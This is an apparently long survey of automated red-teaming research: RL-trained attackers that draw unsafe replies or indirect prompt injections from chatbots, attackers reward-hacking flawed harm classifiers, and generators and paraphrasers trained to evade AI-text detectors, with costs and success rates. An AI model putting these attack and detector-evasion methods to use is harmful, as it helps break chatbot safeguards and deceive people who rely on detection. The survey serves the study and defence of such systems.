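All these attackers had the same general goal, a toxic reply. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives each attack its own goal. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with a yes/no question that tests whether a reply meets it. During training, the attacker receives a goal and a simple example attack. A prompted language model then answers that goal's question about the target's reply, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a reward, called a rule-based reward.

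Other reward terms encourage variety. The attacker gets a higher reward if its first attempt stays close to the example, since the examples already differ from one another. It then makes several more attempts at the same goal and gets a higher reward if each differs from the earlier ones. In one version, the researchers remove the part of each attack's embedding that reflects its goal, so the comparison covers only style and tactics.

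They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. For attacks meant to draw out unsafe replies, the success reward was the average of the rule-based reward and the score from OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives averages over three training runs. Diversity is the average distance between embeddings. The last two columns show how often each judge counted an attack as a success.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success by moderation score | Success at the assigned goal |
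|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
| Plain RL on the moderation score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| RL with novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Generated goals, trained on repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarded for varied style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

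Compared with plain RL, generated goals and repeated attempts increased diversity about sevenfold and lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. The last column shows that most successful attacks drew out something unsafe, but not what the attacker had been told to draw out. Because the success reward was an average, an attacker could earn half of it by drawing out a response that the moderation service flagged and ignoring the goal, and the researchers found that attackers often did this. Results also varied widely between runs, most of all with novelty rewards.

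The second test was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a chatbot reads for its user, such as a web page. A general harm classifier cannot grade these attacks, because the same reply may be correct for one user's request and a successful attack on another's. The prompted model was therefore the only judge of success. Attacks worked 2% of the time without training, 32% after training on single attempts, and 42% after training on repeated attempts, with little loss of diversity. The reward did not include a moderation score, so the attacker could not earn half of the reward while ignoring its goal.

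### A target that learns to resist

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that even GFlowNet attackers concentrate on the weaknesses that are easiest to find. The attackers' prompts could score as varied on the usual embedding measure and still fall mostly into one of Llama Guard's categories, such as privacy.

The researchers' remedy was to remove the easy weaknesses during training. At regular intervals, they fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts that had worked so far, so those prompts stopped earning rewards. They also reset the attacker to its original weights, so that it would not keep producing the same kinds of prompts, and kept all the successful prompts in one collection. After about five rounds, the variety of prompts stopped increasing. Llama Guard 2, the classifier that supplied the reward, stayed the same throughout.

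To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a target on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet and another on prompts from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the first copy, while the GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the second. The paper presents this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the two rates come from different targets, so their ratio does not show how much stronger the attacker became. The results do show that the Active Attacks prompts cover nearly everything in the GFlowNet prompts, but not the reverse. The additional fine-tuning in Active Attacks increased training time by about 6%.

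Targets trained on these prompts also resisted a wider mix of attacks. On average across four models, they withstood 99.7% of the attacks from all the methods in the study, compared with 91.0% after training on GFlowNet prompts and 39.6% with no extra training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses self-play, in which attacker and target train against each other continuously, and adds a penalty for repetitive attacks to the attacker's reward.

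### Refusal as a reward

A refusal classifier measures whether a reply declines the request, while a harm classifier measures how harmful its content is. The two often agree, since a refusal usually contains nothing harmful, but not always. A chatbot may go along with a dangerous request but give a vague or useless answer, which is neither a refusal nor very harmful. It may also decline the request but discuss the subject in enough detail to raise the reply's harm score.

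An attacker's reward could be 1 minus the probability that the target refuses. This needs no definition of harm, but the reward is high for any question the target will answer, including a harmless one about the weather. It therefore makes sense only if something else requires the attacker to make a harmful request.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Atoxia* how much the choice of measure can matter. They trained attackers without a classifier, using the probability that the target model gave to a particular harmful answer as the reward. They then tested the attacks on other models and counted successes in two ways, by searching the replies for listed keywords, a crude test of whether the model had complied, and by asking a GPT-4 model whether the reply was toxic. With a single attempt per request, one attacker's success rate on GPT-4o was 41.4% by keywords and 25.0% by the toxicity check.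 On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 39.4% and 13.5%.

*GPT-Red* (2026), a self-play system, rewards its attacker for how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, rather than on a yes/no basis. A useless answer therefore earns little reward, even if the target did not refuse.

Refusal is a more natural reward for the defender. In *CHASE* (2026), the target gets zero for complying with a harmful prompt and at least 0.55 for refusing. A language model can add a bonus for a well-reasoned refusal that directs the user to something safe. The target trains with GRPO, which scores each reply relative to the others in its group, so the 0.55 matters only when some replies in the group comply. If every reply refuses, training improves only the quality of the refusals. The target learns to resist mainly from disguised prompts that used to work.

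Attacker models can also refuse to write attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time. Beutel and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a model without safety training.

### A general-purpose attacker

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA took the idea of separate goals further in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an attacker without a harm classifier, and it takes any goal described in plain language, including goals absent from its training.

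For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, general ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for deciding whether a reply achieves the goal. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, combines an example and a disguise into an attack. The target replies, and a judge model applies the rubric. Successful attacks earn a high reward, failed attacks earn much less, and outputs with no readable attack earn the least. Training uses GRPO. Qwen3-8B learned to attack despite its safety training.

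The 15 training goals were mostly kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs. The six held-out goals were mostly about code, including malware and programs that call nonexistent software packages. Training raised the best attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the held-out goals. Another version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

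These figures show that the attacker improved somewhat on new goals, but much less than on familiar ones. The two results are hard to compare directly because a language model graded attempts at the training goals using the generated rubrics, while programs that search for fixed patterns graded attempts at the held-out goals. Such programs can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, or mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a success. For some held-out goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the large model had changed the goal so much when writing examples that the attacker was pursuing a different one. More than one pass through the training data also lowered success on some held-out goals, which suggests that the attacker was specialising.

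On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. Adding a reward for diversity improved both success and diversity in some runs but made others collapse.

### What the published classifiers contributed

The main experiments obtained their success scores in different ways:

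| Experiment | Source of the score in training |
|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | A classifier they trained on a public set of conversations |
| Casper and colleagues, toxic text | Classifiers they trained on labels from a published toxicity classifier |
| Hong and colleagues | A published hate-speech classifier |
| Lee and colleagues | The same hate-speech classifier for older targets, Llama Guard for safety-trained ones |
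| Beutel and colleagues, unsafe replies | OpenAI's moderation service and a prompted language model |
| Beutel and colleagues, prompt injection | A prompted language model |
| Yun and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | A prompted language model with a generated rubric |

Perez and colleagues considered the Perspective API, but it was inaccurate on their chatbot's replies because it did not take the earlier conversation into account. The published labelled data helped them instead. Hong, Lee, Yun and their colleagues relied much more on published classifiers, which gave them a ready-made reward.

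A prompted language model could probably have replaced the harm classifier in most of the experiments from 2024 onwards. Beutel and colleagues and Padmakumar and colleagues both trained effective attackers with one. A classifier doesn't necessarily need less compute, since Padmakumar and colleagues' standard judge, Qwen3-8B, has about as many parameters as Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard is also itself a language model that reads a written policy, so the distinction between the two kinds of judge is not sharp. Whether a prompted model would have worked in 2022 is less certain, because language models were then much worse at following such instructions. A direct test would train the same attacker once with each kind of judge. Yun and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced Llama Guard 2 with another guard model, and Active Attacks still outperformed the GFlowNet.

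The choice of classifier affects which attacks an attacker finds. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their hate-speech classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more subjects, their attacker began to find cybersecurity attacks. Attackers trained with plain RL or novelty rewards did not, even with the new classifier, so broad coverage helps only if the attacker explores enough to use it. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided harm classifiers because the classifiers' training data contain few examples of harms such as malware or stolen data.

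Casper and colleagues question the value of red teaming with an existing classifier. They argue that if a classifier can already detect the failures, the developer could use it to filter the chatbot's training data or its replies. Hong and colleagues respond that with filtering, the chatbot may have to generate several answers before one passes, and perhaps none will. They prefer to find the failures before release and train the chatbot to avoid them. To defend against misuse of their own method, Lee and colleagues recommend filtering replies with the classifier used to train the attacker. This filter would stop the replies that earned the attacker its reward, but not harmful replies that the classifier fails to detect.

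## When the harm classifier rewards the wrong thing

An attacker model is trained to raise a score, but some outputs raise the score without causing the harm that the score is meant to measure. Researchers call it reward hacking when training makes such outputs more common. Reward hacking wastes the attacker's training and can fill a red team's records with failures that never happened. The table gives invented examples of four ways to earn an undeserved reward.

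| Fault | Invented example | Why it earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text that only looks toxic | Asked to insult the people of a made-up village, the chatbot replies that it won't call them stupid, smelly or ugly. | The classifier responds to the rude words, although the reply is a refusal. |
| Off-target reply | The attacker's goal is to make the chatbot reveal a secret pie recipe. The chatbot swears about the weather instead. | The swearing is offensive, but it has nothing to do with the goal. |
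| Empty compliance | Asked how to steal a garden gnome, the chatbot replies, "Certainly! Make a good plan and follow it carefully." | A refusal classifier finds no refusal. |
| Fault in the scoring pipeline | The chatbot's server crashes and returns a blank reply. | The software counts every reply without a refusal as a success. |

Empty compliance is a flaw of refusal-based rewards in particular. A more accurate refusal classifier would not fix it, because the chatbot did go along with the request.

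### Refusals that score as toxic

Lee and colleagues compared Llama Guard and a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier as rewards for training an attacker against the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat. With the RoBERTa classifier, the attacker learned to write violent requests, mostly about invented groups of people. The chatbot refused them, but its refusals repeated the violent words. In the four exchanges that the paper prints, the RoBERTa classifier gave scores from 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard gave at most 0.02. The paper defines the score as covering the prompt and reply together, so the wording of the prompts may also have raised the RoBERTa scores.

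Attackers trained with plain RL or novelty rewards exploited the RoBERTa classifier in the same way. The team chose Llama Guard for targets with safety training because it reduced the problem. The paper gives examples of the false alarms but not their rate, so it is hard to say how much Llama Guard helped. The team also used Llama Guard both to assign rewards and to count successes, so the reported success rates may include its false alarms.

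Hong and colleagues had checked the same RoBERTa classifier for this problem and found little sign of it. They used two other toxicity classifiers to score replies that their attackers had drawn from another model, Dolly-v2-7B. The correlations with the RoBERTa scores were 0.95 and 0.92, so they concluded that their attackers had not overfitted to a single classifier.

Both findings can hold because the target models behave differently. Dolly was not trained on human preferences to avoid toxic replies, so it often complied with offensive prompts. Offensive words and real toxicity therefore tended to appear together, and any classifier that detected the words would usually be right. Llama-2-7b-chat repeats the offensive words while refusing, so the same classifier can flag a reply that isn't toxic. When a target hardly ever gives a toxic reply, triggering these false alarms may be the easiest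 way for the attack generator to earn reward.

Two classifiers' scores can also be highly correlated and still differ in ways that an attacker could exploit. Suppose two classifiers each give 1,000 replies a score of 0 or 1. Both flag the same 480 replies and pass another 480, but one of them wrongly flags the remaining 40, which are all refusals. The correlation is still 0.92. If an attacker were trained on the classifier that flags those refusals, against a target that always refuses, it could learn to elicit only replies like those 40.

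Hong and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7b-chat fit this explanation. They scored the model's replies with one of the two comparison classifiers, which was trained to detect subtle prejudice. It gave a toxicity score of 0.987 to a reply saying that cats are not sentient and so cannot be friends with humans. Prejudiced writing often claims that a group lacks some ability, which may be why the score was so high. Two classifiers can also agree because both make this kind of mistake.

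Sixteen people also tried to draw toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, using 100 prompts in total, and no reply scored above 0.5. The paper cites this as evidence that automated red teaming finds failures people overlook. However, the people were trying to provoke real toxicity, while the attacker could find harmless replies that the classifier misjudged.

The team also asked GPT-4 to judge replies from Dolly, and its verdicts matched the RoBERTa classifier's about 75% of the time. According to the table's labels, GPT-4 confirmed only 53% of the replies that the classifier had called toxic. The accuracy figures beside the table suggest that its axes may be reversed, in which case the share would be 87%. GPT-4's instructions counted anything that could make anyone uncomfortable as toxic, so GPT-4 probably flagged more replies than the classifier did, which also makes 87% more likely.

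### Attacks that lose sight of the goal

The problem persists with newer harm classifiers. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that a target model would answer them. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored each reply 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial or 1 for unsafe. When this score was the only reward, the average reward kept rising during training while the rewritten prompts drifted away from the original requests. In one case, a request for someone's social security number became a prompt that contained only formatting rules.

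Zhang and colleagues blame overfitting to Qwen3Guard, which gave high scores even when a prompt did not reliably produce harm. They therefore give no reward unless the prompt is similar enough to the original request. Earlier methods compared the request with the target's reply, but checking the prompt lets the attacker discard prompts that have lost the goal before querying the target. The check keeps the attacker on topic but doesn't measure whether a reply is harmful. Qwen3Guard also judged the final results, so they are open to the same doubt about false alarms as the Llama Guard experiments.

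Before training their general-purpose attacker, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers for one goal at a time. The reward came directly from a single detector in garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These attackers typically wrote simpler attacks and showed more reward hacking than the later ones, which were trained with varied goals and rubrics.

The malware detector, for example, searched the reply for patterns typical of computer code, so it could detect that the target had written a program but not whether the program was harmful. One attack that counted as a success was a polite request for a simple network-monitoring script. The target supplied an ordinary script and a warning to get permission before using it. This is close to empty compliance, since the target did what the prompt asked without producing anything clearly malicious. The researchers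 acknowledge that some of the behaviour they drew out was broader than the dangerous kind they sought.

The researchers report no rate of reward hacking. Their later experiments changed the goals and prompts as well as the source of the reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the varied judges. One of the researchers, Leon Derczynski, is the lead author of the paper that introduced garak, so the team had little reason to exaggerate the faults of garak's detectors.

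### Wins that never happened

Sometimes the fault lies outside the classifier. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained against the guardrails of a financial-services system. When the researchers checked early results by hand, they found that the logged wins could overstate the confirmed failures, though they do not say by how much. The guardrail might have been unavailable or let everything through after an error, or the judge might have counted a correct refusal as a success.

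To prevent this, the bank's software gives no reward for a blank reply or an unreadable score, and it leaves both out of training. In attacks on a detector of personal information, the attacker must hide a particular detail, such as a phone number, in a text without setting off the detector. The easiest way to avoid detection is to leave the number out or change a digit, so the software gives a reward only if the text still contains the original detail.

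In most of the bank's records, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had judged whether an attack broke the intended policy. To check for off-target replies, the researchers searched for attacks that the judge had counted as wins even though its own explanation pointed to some other failure. One of them reviewed 274 of these and found that none had achieved its goal. The result does not show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers had picked out suspicious cases. It also does not show that the attacker had learned to cause them, since a judge can make mistakes that an attacker never learns to exploit.

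Liu and colleagues then tested possible replacements for Opus. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of a written judgement. It rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81%. It also rejected about a third of all the wins that Opus had recorded, so its general strictness explains part of this result. Laya, a much smaller open model, agreed with 92% of Opus's verdicts after training on them, compared with 80% for Jev. Laya may also have learned Opus's mistakes, so its higher agreement does not show that it is the better judge. The researchers did not test Laya on the false wins and have not yet trained an attacker with any of the replacements.

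### Testing a judge before using it

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), by Lee, Moon and colleagues, proposes a way to test a judge before and during training. The researchers wanted to train safer chatbots, so their reward was high when Jev's harm score was low. They work at the telecommunications company KT and at two universities in South Korea. Neither their paper nor the bank's lists an author at TypeSafe.

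The tests have four stages:

1. Before training, the developer fixes the question put to the judge and a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of its verdicts are correct on a small labelled set.
2. The judge scores replies that people have already labelled, which shows whether it mostly misses harm or mostly raises false alarms.
3. During training, two other judges measure how much harm the reward judge confidently passes.
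4. People read a sample of the replies from the end of training.

If the supplier releases a new version of the judge, the developer rechecks the threshold and repeats the second and third stages. Rescoring all 4,324 labelled items with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents.

On one labelled set, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful replies as harmless but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Other judges made many of the same mistakes. An updated version of Llama Guard also missed 15 of the 30, but it would probably have missed only about three if the two models' errors were independent. A second classifier may therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than the second's accuracy suggests.

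When the reward was Jev's probability, the amount of harm, as measured by Qwen3Guard, that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs. When the reward was a yes/no version of Jev's score, that amount rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. A standard safety benchmark would not have revealed this increase, because the attack success rate on the benchmark fell from about 29% to about 16% in the same two runs.

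The human check was less clear. Lee, Moon and colleagues found only 10 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and the two annotators had not independently agreed that any of them was harmful. Even the strongest language models they tried caught only one of the 10. People may also disagree about some of the replies that both Jev and these models missed.

A chatbot in safety training can exploit a judge that misses harm, while an attacker can exploit one that flags harmless replies. Since Jev confidently missed harm but raised no confident false alarms, it might be a more reliable reward for an attacker than for a chatbot developer. None of these studies tested this, and an attacker might still find false alarms that do not occur in ordinary test data.

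### Does a better classifier make a better reward?

If a published classifier's errors make it less useful to attackers, then correcting them for defence should also make it a better reward. Suppose a developer stops a classifier from flagging refusals that repeat violent words. Moderators get fewer false alarms, and an attack generator can no longer earn a reward by provoking refusals. Lee and colleagues got a more reliable reward for attacks when they switched from the RoBERTa classifier to Llama Guard, a defensive tool.

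A more accurate classifier can still be harder to learn from. With Llama Guard as the reward, the attacker trained with novelty rewards never got a response from Llama-2-7b-chat or Gemma-2b-it that scored above 0.2, so it had very little reward to learn from. The GFlowNet attacker explored more widely and collected 9,021 successful prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat. Training also depends on small differences between scores. When Lee, Moon and colleagues trained a Llama model as a chatbot, the yes/no version of Jev's score gave every reply in a group the same reward for 92% of the groups with harmful prompts. Using probabilities instead lowered this to 70% to 75%. A classifier that became more accurate but gave nearly all its scores as 0 or 1 could be a worse reward.

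The claim fails where an attacker can verify success without the classifier. The bank's software checks whether a chatbot has leaked its hidden instructions by searching the reply for passages that match them. An outsider may not have those instructions, but can easily check whether a chatbot's code calls a software package that doesn't exist, which is one of the failures garak looks for. Correcting a harm classifier would not affect either kind of attack.

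An attacker can also check the results after training. If one in 20 rewarded prompts draws a harmful reply, an attacker who reads the replies to 1,000 of them would find about 50 real successes. A better classifier would save much of that work, but the attacker could manage without one. Checking is useless only if training has produced nothing but false alarms. The claim is therefore strongest for harms that are a matter of judgement, when the attacker has no other affordable judge. Attackers are less often in that position now that a language model can judge replies using a written rubric.

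## Text generators trained against AI-text detectors

An attacker can more easily check whether a text evades a content detector than whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because the detector's output gives the answer. That output does not show whether the text is still worth reading or whether another detector would flag it. Nicks and colleagues published the first thorough study of both questions.

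### The first thorough test

Their generator was the base version of Llama 2 7B, which continues a text instead of answering questions. Given the first eight tokens of a web page, it wrote about 120 more, and the team trained it with DPO on pairs of these continuations ranked by a detector. They trained three models against each detector, with different KL penalties, and reported the one that evaded best, provided its perplexity on human web pages had risen by no more than 1. This perplexity measures how well the model still predicts human writing, so it can reveal damage to the model, but it does not measure the quality of the model's own text.

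Training lowered the AUROC of the larger version of OpenAI's 2019 detector from 0.84 to 0.63, while perplexity rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. With the weakest penalty, AUROC fell to 0.28 and perplexity rose to 11.7. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the model's text as more human than text by people. Longer texts are normally easier to detect, but after training, doubling the length raised AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 before.

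The team also trained against four commercial detectors. Originality's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.62, while Sapling's barely changed. GPTZero and Winston were already close to chance on these short texts before training, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53. The paper's tables give two different AUROCs for GPTZero after training, 0.57 and 0.16, apparently for the same model. The model that wrote nonsense under the weakest penalty lowered GPTZero's AUROC to 0.06, with a perplexity of 29.8. One of its continuations began as a neuroscience abstract and then described British battalions in Singapore.

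Fewer than 10,000 scored texts were enough to train a model to evade OpenAI's detector, and the commercial services would usually charge less than $150 to score that many. The training and test prompts covered the same mix of topics, so an attacker who needs text on new topics might have to pay for more.

Some attackers may not need to query the detector. Nicks and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on its own essays, ranked by OpenAI's detector, and the detector's AUROC on new essays fell from 0.83 to 0.26. When they trained another copy on ChatGPT's answers to general instructions, ranked by the same detector, the AUROC on essays still fell to 0.43. One person could therefore score a single collection of texts and share it with others, who could train different models on it.

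The test closest to classroom use had Zephyr, a small chat model, write short stories. The detector, Originality, caught 89% of them at 1% FPR before training and 32% after about two hours of training on ranked GPT-4 stories. A second round of training, on ranked stories from the trained model itself, lowered the figure to 23%. AUROC fell much less sharply, from 0.94 to 0.85 and then to 0.71.

It is unclear how much the training harmed the writing. GPT-4 compared text from the original Llama 2 with text from a model trained against OpenAI's detector, and it preferred the trained model's text 52% of the time. With the weakest penalty, this fell to 41%. Human readers compared 182 pairs and preferred the original model's text in 61% of their judgements. However, the trained model in their comparison was trained against a different detector, Originality, so the difference in results may come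 from the models as much as from the judges. Neither test checked facts. One continuation in the paper gives a university's figure as 0.47% and the national average as 1,245.9 times higher, which would be 586%.

### Why evasion carries over from some detectors

Nicks and colleagues also tested each trained model against detectors that weren't used in its training. Training against the easiest open-source detector to beat, a simple test of average word probability, lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, but lowered the median over all six detectors only from 0.80 to 0.74. OpenAI's larger detector was harder to beat, and training against it lowered the median to 0.65. They concluded that the harder a detector is to beat, the better the evasion carries over to other detectors. They suggest that a strong detector relies on features that any other accurate detector also uses.

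The case of the perfect detector supports this explanation, because writing more like a person would also lower the score given by any other accurate detector. Exploiting weaknesses specific to a crude detector may not help against other detectors.

But a detector can be hard to beat and still be inaccurate. The table shows the results for the four commercial detectors and OpenAI's larger one. Before training, the median AUROC of all five was 0.75.

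| Detector used as the reward | Its AUROC before training | Its AUROC after training | Median AUROC of all five after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI's larger detector | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Winston | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Sapling resisted training about as well as any of the detectors, yet training against it hardly changed the median. A detector's accuracy before training is a better guide than its resistance, as the final median tended to be lower when the detector started out more accurate. Initial accuracy also helps explain the result for DetectGPT, which the team left out of their graph as an outlier. DetectGPT was easy to beat, falling from 0.81 to 0.47, but it was fairly accurate at the start, and training against it gave the lowest median, 0.53. (The individual figures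 in the paper give 0.57, which would still be the lowest.) A test based on word ranks is an exception to the pattern. It started at only 0.75, but training against it still lowered the median to 0.60. The evidence is thin, with ten detectors and one reported model for each.

A median can also hide failures, such as when training against DetectGPT made the text slightly easier for both versions of OpenAI's detector to catch. Training against OpenAI's larger detector lowered the AUROC of the four commercial detectors by an average of about 0.08 according to the paper's table, although the figure in its introduction is 0.15. Nearly all of the drop came from Originality, which is built on a model similar to the one behind OpenAI's detector.

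### Training less of the generator

Fine-tuning takes more computation as models grow, and two designs avoid fine-tuning the main generator. In *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?*, Kumarage, Sheth and colleagues (2023) left the generator's weights unchanged and trained only eight "virtual tokens", lists of numbers placed in front of the written prompt. The reward was the probability that the detector assigned to human authorship. The attack lowered the detectors' F1 score, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The drop averaged about 42% for a version of OpenAI's detector that the team had retrained on each generator's text, and about 22% for DetectGPT. A small network could then convert the virtual tokens for use with another generator, so attacking that generator took less training.

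Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing the Machine*, instead trained a small model and used it to steer a large one. They call the method HUMPA. The small model learns to evade Fast-DetectGPT through DPO, as in the earlier study. When the large model writes, the software adjusts the probability of every possible next token:

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability / original small model's probability)^α

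Suppose the large model gives "moreover" a probability of 0.6 and "also" 0.4. Training has changed the small model's probabilities from 0.5 for each word to 0.25 for "moreover" and 0.75 for "also". At α = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so the new probabilities are one-third and two-thirds. A larger α increases both evasion and the risk to quality. Wang and colleagues prove that if the small model has reached the ideal DPO solution for a penalty β, the steered model is equivalent to a large model fine-tuned with a penalty of β/α.

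The method needs the large model's probabilities for every next token, so it suits models whose weights are public. Sampling and fine-tuning took about 14 hours for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 51 hours for the 70-billion-parameter version. Steering also increases the larger model's generation time from 28 to 47 seconds per text.

The paper's abstract reports an average AUROC drop of 70.4%, but that figure is for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, and for Mixtral, the generator on which the attack worked best. On the large Llama 3 model, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.77 and Binoculars' from 1.00 to 0.86. Scores for the text's content and wording fell only slightly, partly because the team chose α to keep those losses within a set limit. The attack also worked on German text when the small model had trained only on English, which suggests that some of what it learned was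 not specific to particular words.

### Paraphrasers

A paraphraser rewrites finished text, so an attacker can use it on the output of any chatbot, including one that only its developer can train. Commercial humanizers also rewrite finished text.

In *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2025) first used RL to train generators of short social media posts against a detector they had built themselves. Its detection rate fell from over 90% to below 17%, depending on the size of the generator. They had to add constraints to the reward to stop the generator from simply inserting special characters. They then trained a paraphraser on the rewrites that DetectGPT scored as least likely to be AI-generated. Repeated passes lowered DetectGPT's detection rate from 88.6% to 8.7%.

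*AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) used commercial detectors directly as rewards in RL. David and Gervais trained six paraphrasers with GRPO, each against one detector, and tested them on 300 AI rewrites of news summaries. Originality classified 94% of the texts from the paraphraser trained against it as human, up from none, but its AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.80. Most of the texts scored below the threshold for an AI verdict but higher than most human texts, so a lower threshold would catch some of them again. Sapling's AUROC fell much further against the paraphraser trained on it, from 0.98 to 0.12.

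A high success rate can also make a failed attack look successful. OpenAI's detector classified 96% of the texts from the paraphraser trained against it as human, but it had classified all of the AI texts as human before the attack. Its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.77, so the attack made the texts easier for the detector to tell from human ones.

David and Gervais had each paraphraser write eight versions of a passage and kept the one with the lowest average detector score. Their results therefore reflect both selection and training, and the attacker still needs a detector after training. The paraphrases were close to the originals by a standard similarity measure, but the researchers noticed that the meaning occasionally changed, mostly in technical text.

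MASH, the method of Gu and colleagues, needs much less computing power. Its paraphraser is a version of BART with about 0.1 billion parameters, which can be trained on one ordinary graphics card in 7.5 hours. Because AI texts paired with human versions are hard to find, the team took human texts that the detector accepted and had language models rewrite them in an AI style that it flagged. They trained the paraphraser to turn the rewrites back into the originals, then trained it with DPO on pairs of human texts and its own failed attempts. The study's queries to commercial detectors cost less than $20 in total.

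On average, 92% of the paraphrased texts passed as human across five detectors and six kinds of writing, but some would have passed without the attack. One of the detectors, the commercial service Scribbr, caught only 34% to 54% of AI texts before the attack. On news articles, it missed about 64% of AI texts before the attack and 59% after it, so the attack seems to have achieved nothing there. The results are more convincing against the RoBERTa detectors that the team had trained for each kind of writing. Those detectors were at least 98.9% accurate before the attack, and between 73% and 100% of the paraphrases got past them.

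The paraphraser's prose was poor, averaging 0.47 on GRUEN, an automatic measure of writing quality that runs from 0 to 1. The team then had GPT-5 polish it sentence by sentence, keeping a change only if the detector still accepted the text. The polishing raised the average to 0.67.

Gu and colleagues also adapted the method of Nicks and colleagues to a paraphraser with half a billion parameters, and at most 8% of its texts got past Binoculars. They argue that such a model produces too little human-like writing for DPO to build on, which is why their own paraphraser first learns from human texts. Nicks and colleagues had used a much larger model to write new text, so this test does not show that their results were wrong.

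### StealthRL

The StealthRL paraphraser of Ranganath and Ramesh trained against two detectors at once and then faced two held-out detectors.

| Detector | Role | AUROC before and after | AI texts caught at 1% FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | In the reward | 0.806 → 0.691 | 20.3% → 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | In the reward | 0.661 → 0.089 | 38.8% → 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Held out | 0.705 → 0.055 | 36.7% → 0.2% |
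| MAGE's detector | Held out | 0.983 → 0.891 | 84.3% → 8.9% |
| Average | | 0.79 → 0.43 | 45.0% → 2.4% |

Two more runs of the trained paraphraser gave almost the same results. But three of the four detectors were weak before the attack, and on average 55% of the AI texts already passed. The weak ones included OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and a version of Binoculars that ran on two GPT-2 models. When Wang and colleagues ran Binoculars with newer models, it separated Llama 2's text from human text perfectly, though on a different collection. Binoculars measures predictability, as Fast-DetectGPT does, so it is a weak test of transfer. The result for MAGE's detector is the most informative, because that detector was strong at the start, works differently and was not used in the training.

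An ordinary paraphrase by a language model with no training against a detector lowered the average share caught from 45.0% to 28.4%. Training lowered it further, to 2.4%.

Binoculars rated the trained paraphraser's output as more human than a human-written text in about 94% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.055), so the paraphraser had not simply learned to write like a person. The paraphrases' perplexity was 149, compared with 27 for the original AI texts. A detector's owner might catch many of the paraphrases by also flagging scores that are unusually human, until an attacker trained against that rule too.

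The paraphrases also lost much of the meaning. They scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, while ordinary paraphrases scored 0.97. A small version of GPT-5 rated their writing 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore describe StealthRL as a stress test for detectors and do not claim that it matches ordinary paraphrasing in quality.

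### How much the detector adds

An attacker can also train a generator to write more like people without using a detector. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (Pedrotti, Papucci et al., 2025) used DPO to train generators on about 7,000 pairs of news articles, always preferring the human article to the AI one on the same subject. After one round of training Llama 3.1, the Binoculars detector's F1 score, averaged over the human and AI classes, fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A detector that gives every text the same label also scores 0.33 when half the texts are human. The score of a RoBERTa detector trained on the same kind of articles fell from 1.00 to 0.52.

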